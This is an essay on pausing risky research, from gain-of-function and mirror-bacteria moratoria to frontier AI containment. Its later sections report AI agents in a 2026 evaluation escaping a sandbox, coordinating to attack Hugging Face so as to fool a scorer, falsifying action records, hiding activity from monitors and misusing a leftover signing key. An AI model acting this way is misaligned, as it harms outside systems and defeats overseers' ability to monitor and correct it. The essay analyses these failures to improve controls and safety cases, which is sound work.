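Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that might make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say these experiments help people recognise dangerous viruses in nature and prepare vaccines. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It halted 21 projects and later allowed about half to resume.

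This time, the government commissioned research to inform its decision. Accidents were the easier part to study because laboratories had been having them for decades. Earlier in 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani had cited at least four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at secure American laboratories, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. At this rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one infection. With only four cases, chance variation alone gives the annual rate a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.05 to 0.5 per cent.

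An infected worker does not necessarily start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby allowed for this and put the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had carried out one of the disputed influenza experiments, replied with an estimate for his own laboratory. He reduced the infection rate for each of the laboratory's extra protections in turn and arrived at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

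The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier was right that a rate from other laboratories might not apply to his. But multiplying the reductions assumes that the protections fail independently, and a tired or careless worker could defeat several at once. His result also does not account for the chance that his model is wrong. As with Mangano's figure for the Large Hadron Collider, the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater than the estimated risk.

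The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific produced the commissioned study, which ran to about a thousand pages. Its analysts considered the data on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would happen, so they focused on how much worse an accident with a modified virus would be than the same accident with an unmodified one. This comparison was enough to rank experiments by danger, but the government could not use it to determine whether the most dangerous ones were safe enough. A federal advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

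### Why misuse stayed open

Gryphon's analysts calculated the risk from accidents but had to use rougher scoring for theft and attacks on laboratories. They gave only a description of the danger that someone might misuse published results.

More research could narrow the uncertainty about laboratory accidents. Staff spill things, tear gloves and skip steps often enough for researchers to count the mistakes, and the rate changes little from year to year. A government that required every laboratory to report its infections and near misses could have a much better estimate of the risk within a few years. The 2014 pause did not lead to such a system, even though accidents were the easier half of the problem to study.

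Misuse depends on who wants to cause harm, what they already know and what equipment they can buy, all of which change. There have been few biological attacks, and most of the attackers lacked the skill to do what the new research might make possible. Their failures are weak evidence about what better-equipped attackers could do. If a published result seems harmless today but becomes dangerous in ten years because the necessary tools are cheaper, nobody can withdraw it from the people who have read it.

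The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a policy of reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risk and whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method. The department had no agreed estimate of the risks, and it reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years.

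### The suspension of 2025

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for the policy's revision or replacement. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that the suspension would last until a safer and more enforceable policy was in place. Ending the suspension therefore required a new policy but no new finding about the danger.

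The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. Research that only might produce such an outcome can receive federal funding after an independent body has reviewed it. The ban does not cover private research without federal funding, because the government would need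 new legislation to stop it.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on possible consequences. The new definition covers more than a list, which misses anything new, but it is harder to apply because it requires more judgement. For example, an outcome counts as possible if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about the same experiment, although the White House had promised rules that would discourage subjective interpretation.

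The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and the review body exists. The policy allows 90 days to set up the body and 180 days to issue the guidance, which takes the process into January 2027. Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, the suspension does more harm the longer it lasts, and no study is under way that would show when to end it.

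### A hazard that only the decisive test would create

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things use almost only one form of each, left-handed for the building blocks of proteins and right-handed for DNA. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, but chemists already make individual mirror molecules. Some could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

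In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They thought scientists were probably at least a decade away from being able to make them. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. They might also resist the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If mirror bacteria could live in the wild, it might be impossible to remove them.

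The pause that followed has been mostly voluntary. Nautilus' *What to know about mirror life* notes that some researchers who had considered making mirror organisms have stopped. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such work, according to ECOticias. But the US policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund.

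Scientists cannot safely make a small batch of mirror bacteria to test whether they would survive among ordinary life, because the test itself could release them. No mirror bacteria are known in nature, which might mean that they cannot survive there, or only that none ever arose.

Researchers can still study parts of the question. At a workshop in September 2025, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants suggested testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. A strong response would be somewhat reassuring, but it would not bound the danger, because an immune system that reacts to a single protein might still fail to stop a whole cell that keeps multiplying. A weak response would be more worrying, although the body might have other defences.

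Mirror bacteria would struggle in the wild because most food would have the wrong handedness, according to a study reported in Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Douglas Cameron, a participant in the workshop, warned that cells able to live on them may be dangerous. The study may therefore make some mirror organisms look less threatening without bounding the danger from others.

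### Where to draw the line

BBC Science Focus quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Scientists disagree about how close research should be allowed to come. Some would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes proteins in cells. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) mentions this red line but does not treat mirror molecules in general as a focus of concern.

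The safety the line would add depends on how many hard steps remain after it. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the workshop, thought that a mirror ribosome might open a workable path to self-replication. Joel Schneider, a chemist, replied that significant technical hurdles might still remain between the ribosome and an organism. If Schneider is right, scientists could make the ribosome, use it to produce drugs and still stop before making an organism. But if the path is as workable as Ellington thought, someone who ignored the warning might be able to complete the last steps.

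Research could narrow this disagreement, but a detailed study of the remaining steps would also help people complete them. That is a reason to set the limit on research earlier than the present evidence strictly requires, and to prefer studies of immunity and ecology, which show how bad the harm would be without making it easier to cause. James Smith, of the foundation that requested the workshop, wanted clear technical milestones at which work would stop while people weighed the evidence. Another participant, Romy Chakraborty, thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. The US ban names mirror organisms but does not mention ribosomes, so it does not settle the matter.

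### Comparing the pauses

| Pause | What stopped | Research meant to settle the matter | What it found | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Review by experts at Asilomar | Little until after the pause | Agreement on graded containment |
| Gain of function, 2014–17 | New US funding for some work on three groups of viruses | A commissioned risk-benefit study | A ranking of accident risks, but no figure for misuse | Review of individual proposals |
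| Gain of function, from 2025 | US funding for a wider range of work | None | Nothing | Due to end when new rules and a review body are in place |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Work towards a living mirror organism | Studies of mirror molecules and ecology | Experts still disagree | No end planned |

The two completed pauses ended because people agreed on controls, not because someone had shown that the work was safe. For recombinant DNA, most of the evidence then came from years of research under those controls, which is learning by doing on a small scale. Both pauses were useful because they gave people time to design rules, but they provide little support for the idea that waiting alone makes a danger clear.

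Graded containment would not suit every danger. Grace imagines an organism that escapes from laboratories about once a month until better precautions halve the rate. This halves the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it only delays the disaster by about a month. Graded containment suited *E. coli* experiments because a typical failure would probably have done little harm. A single escape of mirror bacteria could be catastrophic, so it makes more sense to stop short of building them than to build them in a very secure laboratory.

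These cases prove very little about pauses in general. Even if both completed pauses had succeeded, the failure rate for pauses could still be as high as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Both are also famous cases from the same country, with NIH as the main funder. Recombinant DNA research would probably have had a similarly good record without a moratorium, so that record cannot show that the moratorium prevented anything.

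It is unclear how to judge the gain-of-function pause. The White House has implied that research of this kind may have started the COVID-19 pandemic, while many virologists think the virus came from animals. If such research did start the pandemic, the case-by-case review that replaced the pause failed to prevent the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent, but if the virus came from animals, the pandemic is not evidence of how well the review worked.

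## Running frontier AI research under controls

AI companies use their own form of graded containment. They train and test new models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can access. They give a model more freedom as they become more confident in it. Nobody has bounded the danger from the next model, so safety depends heavily on whether these controls work.

Controls should keep the work within the range that tests have covered, both in how capable the model is and in how many copies run at once. They should also show people when a model behaves differently than it did in those tests. People must be able to notice a problem and shut the model down before the harm is done, and to repair any harm they fail to prevent. An alarm that sounds only after a model escapes may be useless if a single escape could do irreversible damage.

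Many assurances about AI research rest on the assumption that containment will hold. The total risk of running a model in a sandbox includes the chance that the model gets out, even if it can do almost no damage inside, just as a collider's risk includes the chance that the safety argument is flawed. By the rule of three, a company would need about 3 million runs without an escape to show that the model escapes in fewer than one run in a million. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox that the company had tested and approved.

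### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To find out what its models could do, it left out many of the safeguards it gives customers' versions (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). It intended the agents, copies of a model that each work through a task without supervision, to work alone and offline. But they all got software from a shared service, and some found ways to leave messages for one another there and to reach the internet through it.

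Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the episode for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

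The design of the test contributed to this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most agents had already got the answers by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

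Training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that agents in an earlier training run had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and that some had received rewards for answers they obtained that way.

OpenAI later measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT, so the test was more dangerous than the product in this respect. Evaluators have a good reason to remove safeguards, because they can learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to try, but the sandbox then has to provide all the protection that those safeguards did.

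The attack also undermines the usual way of counting tests, because the rule of three assumes independent trials, and here one agent could post a working method for hundreds to use. While the attack was gathering pace, 533 agents were active on the message board. More than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, although they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some declined, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents behaved differently together, as the crowd on the Millennium Bridge did, and testing them one at a time would probably not have revealed this.

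Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic announced in July that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Axios reported that Meta had also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tests went as planned, but these reports make it hard to treat what happened in July as a freak accident at one company.

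### Warnings that did not stop the tests

An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw one agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and took it down. OpenAI's security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the message board, which the people leading this work did not know existed. OpenAI then restarted the evaluations, and on 8 July agents regained access to the internet and set up a new board.

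In effect, OpenAI had restarted after repairing the faults it knew about. The repairs did not address the impossible tasks or a model that would keep looking for another way out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI's investigators connected it to their own agents.

OpenAI already had software that monitored models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but it did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI has refined the system with hindsight from this incident, and catching the same behaviour again is easier than catching something new.

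OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they don't, they are expected to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which might have made a difference on 27 June. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

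An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the break-in came about three days after the new message board appeared, but it might be too slow for more capable agents. More than fifty agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

Monitoring also relies on accurate records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All of it was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But a false transcript misleads an investigator whatever the agent's reason for falsifying it.

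Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent stops. OpenAI had a similar problem on 19 July, when a different model in a separate run found part of a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator account for itself. A company can replace stolen passwords and delete leftover keys if it finds them all, but it cannot reliably recover private data once the data is public. In July, some agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

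### What stopped and what let it restart

Most of OpenAI's pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. They also affected the use of models inside the company.

| What stopped | How long | What came before the restart | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July, varying by workload | New security controls, with a separate check of each workload | OpenAI |
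| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger security, simulated attacks and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and new safety and security requirements | OpenAI |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs to weaknesses that AI agents found by trying to break out | OpenAI |
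| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Nothing, though later models may use the same base model | OpenAI |
| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A date | Anthropic |

Anthropic had also reacted to its own incidents in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

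Keeping the largest run on hold while smaller ones continued was a sensible way to learn, because the smaller runs could produce evidence at lower risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted after the new requirements "were put in place". It is easier to verify that requirements are in place than that models behave well, but it is weaker evidence of safety. On 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and queried a public chatbot.

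OpenAI then asked teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October. It said in a statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This test was far better than the one before the July restart, because the agents doing the testing resembled those that had to be contained. But OpenAI's wording doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones where safety depends on the monitors noticing the agents.

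METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the findings were published.

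GPT-6.1 Astra shows how quickly evidence about one model can go out of date. At the start of September, OpenAI called the model's predecessor, Astra, the company's most aligned to date, meaning the most likely to act as people intend. In tests based on ExploitGym's hardest tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had pursued forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never had. Even 300 tests without a violation would be consistent with a true rate of 1 in 100, and a model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

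By the end of the month, OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than Astra at being honest about its actions and asking permission before going beyond its task. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* praised OpenAI for the decision and for being open about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, the decision is only weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers wanted but that was dangerous to other people.

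OpenAI has since made some of the restrictions permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that leading models should train without live internet access and that companies should not rely on sandboxes alone. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers.

No incident prompted the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Amodei said the extra weeks would go into security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Both steps are cautious, but METR normally needs about two weeks for a single evaluation, so Anthropic would have little time to investigate a worrying result unless it extended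 the wait.

### What the companies had promised

Most leading AI companies had already written rules for when to stop. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the idea behind many of them. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or release if necessary until it does. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that customers cannot easily get such help. People can agree to such a rule even if they disagree about how soon a model will have that ability.

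These rules depend on someone measuring the right capability in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against severe harm during development only once a model reaches the "Critical" level. OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at that level in September. The research model that led the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had not classed it as Critical, so the requirement did not apply to it. A rule based on behaviour, such as stopping when any agent reaches the internet without permission, would have applied in May.

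Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have improved a good deal by copying one another.

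Pausing was one of the weak points. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing or would act "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero for commitments to look for dangers nobody had yet identified, although this is especially important when uncertainty is open-ended.

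Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that they had assessed documents rather than conduct. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that it sometimes behaves better than it has promised to. But its written commitment still leaves so much to its own discretion that an outsider could not use it to show that OpenAI had broken its word. The company says it will respond "appropriately", which may include slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that continuing would pose an "unacceptable" safety risk.

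In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may not prevent a harm its rivals could also cause. But Stelling and colleagues had already warned that if companies judge their own risk against their competitors', they may all lower their standards together. Each could truthfully say it was no worse than the rest. The new condition also makes the pledge weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

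Anthropic's November delay does not show how it would behave in such a race. Two months earlier, Mowshowitz thought the company had a clear lead and had room to hold back its next large models. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones.

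### Making a safety case

A safety case requires a company to explain in advance why its work is safe enough, instead of leaving critics to show that it is not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases in decisions about both developing and releasing AI systems. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably unachievable for AI, but says a safety case's conclusion should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

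Suppose a company wants to run a million training tasks and claims that, on average, fewer than one agent will get out of the sandbox without being caught. It could support this with the following claims and tests.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents try to get out in at most 1 task in 1,000 | No attempts in 3,000 trial tasks |
| The sandbox fails against at most 1 attempt in 100 | No escapes in 300 attempts by a test team |
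| The monitor misses at most 1 escape in 20 | 60 staged escapes, all caught |

At these limits, there would be 1,000 attempts, 10 escapes and an average of 0.5 uncaught escapes. Each limit comes from the rule of three at 95 per cent confidence, so at least one of the three could be wrong up to about 15 per cent of the time.

The multiplication assumes that one escape does not make another more likely, but in July, agents shared what they found. If the first agent to escape tells the others how, the sandbox may stop hardly any later attempts. Nearly 1,000 agents could then get out, and a monitor that misses one in twenty would miss about 50. If they also share a way to avoid the monitor, it could miss nearly all of them.

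The company could add a claim that agents cannot communicate and support it with separate tests. It could also promise to stop the entire run at the first escape it detects. With a monitor that misses one escape in twenty, it would have a 95 per cent chance of catching the first one, and if it stopped the run quickly enough, no other agent could escape. A safety case is useful partly because writing it down exposes assumptions like these to criticism.

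On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It said AI could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The proposal responds to many of July's failures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of its recommendations. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, use their own models to attack the sandbox, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set a level of test recognition that would block the run.

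According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also track where they had used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade other models, so that they could undo its effects.

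Mowshowitz doubted whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put the field far ahead of where it was. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company would need separate arguments for using or selling the model. Giving each manager a veto makes it harder for one enthusiast to push a run through, but all the managers would work for a company that loses money when training stops.

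### Finding an outside judge

Outside reviewers have had access to OpenAI but no authority over its decisions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company without payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But their review did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their findings, though they reported that they had disclosed any important removals. They could therefore tell the public what had happened in July but not whether it was safe to restart.

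Several people in the industry now want stronger controls. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body backed by the government and funded by AI companies, with a mostly independent board. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later need the body's approval to sell them in the United States. Amodei prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

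A body that reviews models only before release would have been too late to prevent the damage in July, because the agents caused it during a test. An industry-funded body could start sooner than a new agency and might find it easier to hire experts, but it would depend on the companies it judges. The agency would be more independent and could compel companies to cooperate if Congress passed the necessary law.

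### A list for the next run

A laboratory that cannot bound the danger of its next run can still write down the following before the run and give it to someone who can hold the laboratory to it.

- Scale limit: the most capable model, the largest number of agents, the tools and the length of time that the evidence covers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations, when a few hundred might have exposed the same weakness with fewer attackers. If one escape could do irreversible harm, reducing the number of agents is not enough, and the laboratory should not run the model with that capability.
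- Evidence for the next step: the number of trials the laboratory will run, how many failures it will accept, and how the trials resemble the planned work. Agents should face the tests in groups as well as singly, and each new model needs fresh tests.
- Stopping trigger: specific events that halt the whole run, such as one agent reaching the internet or contacting another without permission. The work stays stopped unless staff can show that the alarm was false. The laboratory should rehearse the shutdown and time it.
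- Restart condition: an explanation of why the failure happened, a repair that addresses the cause, and a search for any passwords, files or training data that the agents left behind. People who did not make the repair should then try to defeat it.
- Outside judge: a named person or body that can see the unedited records, test the repairs and refuse a restart. The laboratory should not be able to dismiss the judge for refusing, and the judge should publish the reasons for each decision.
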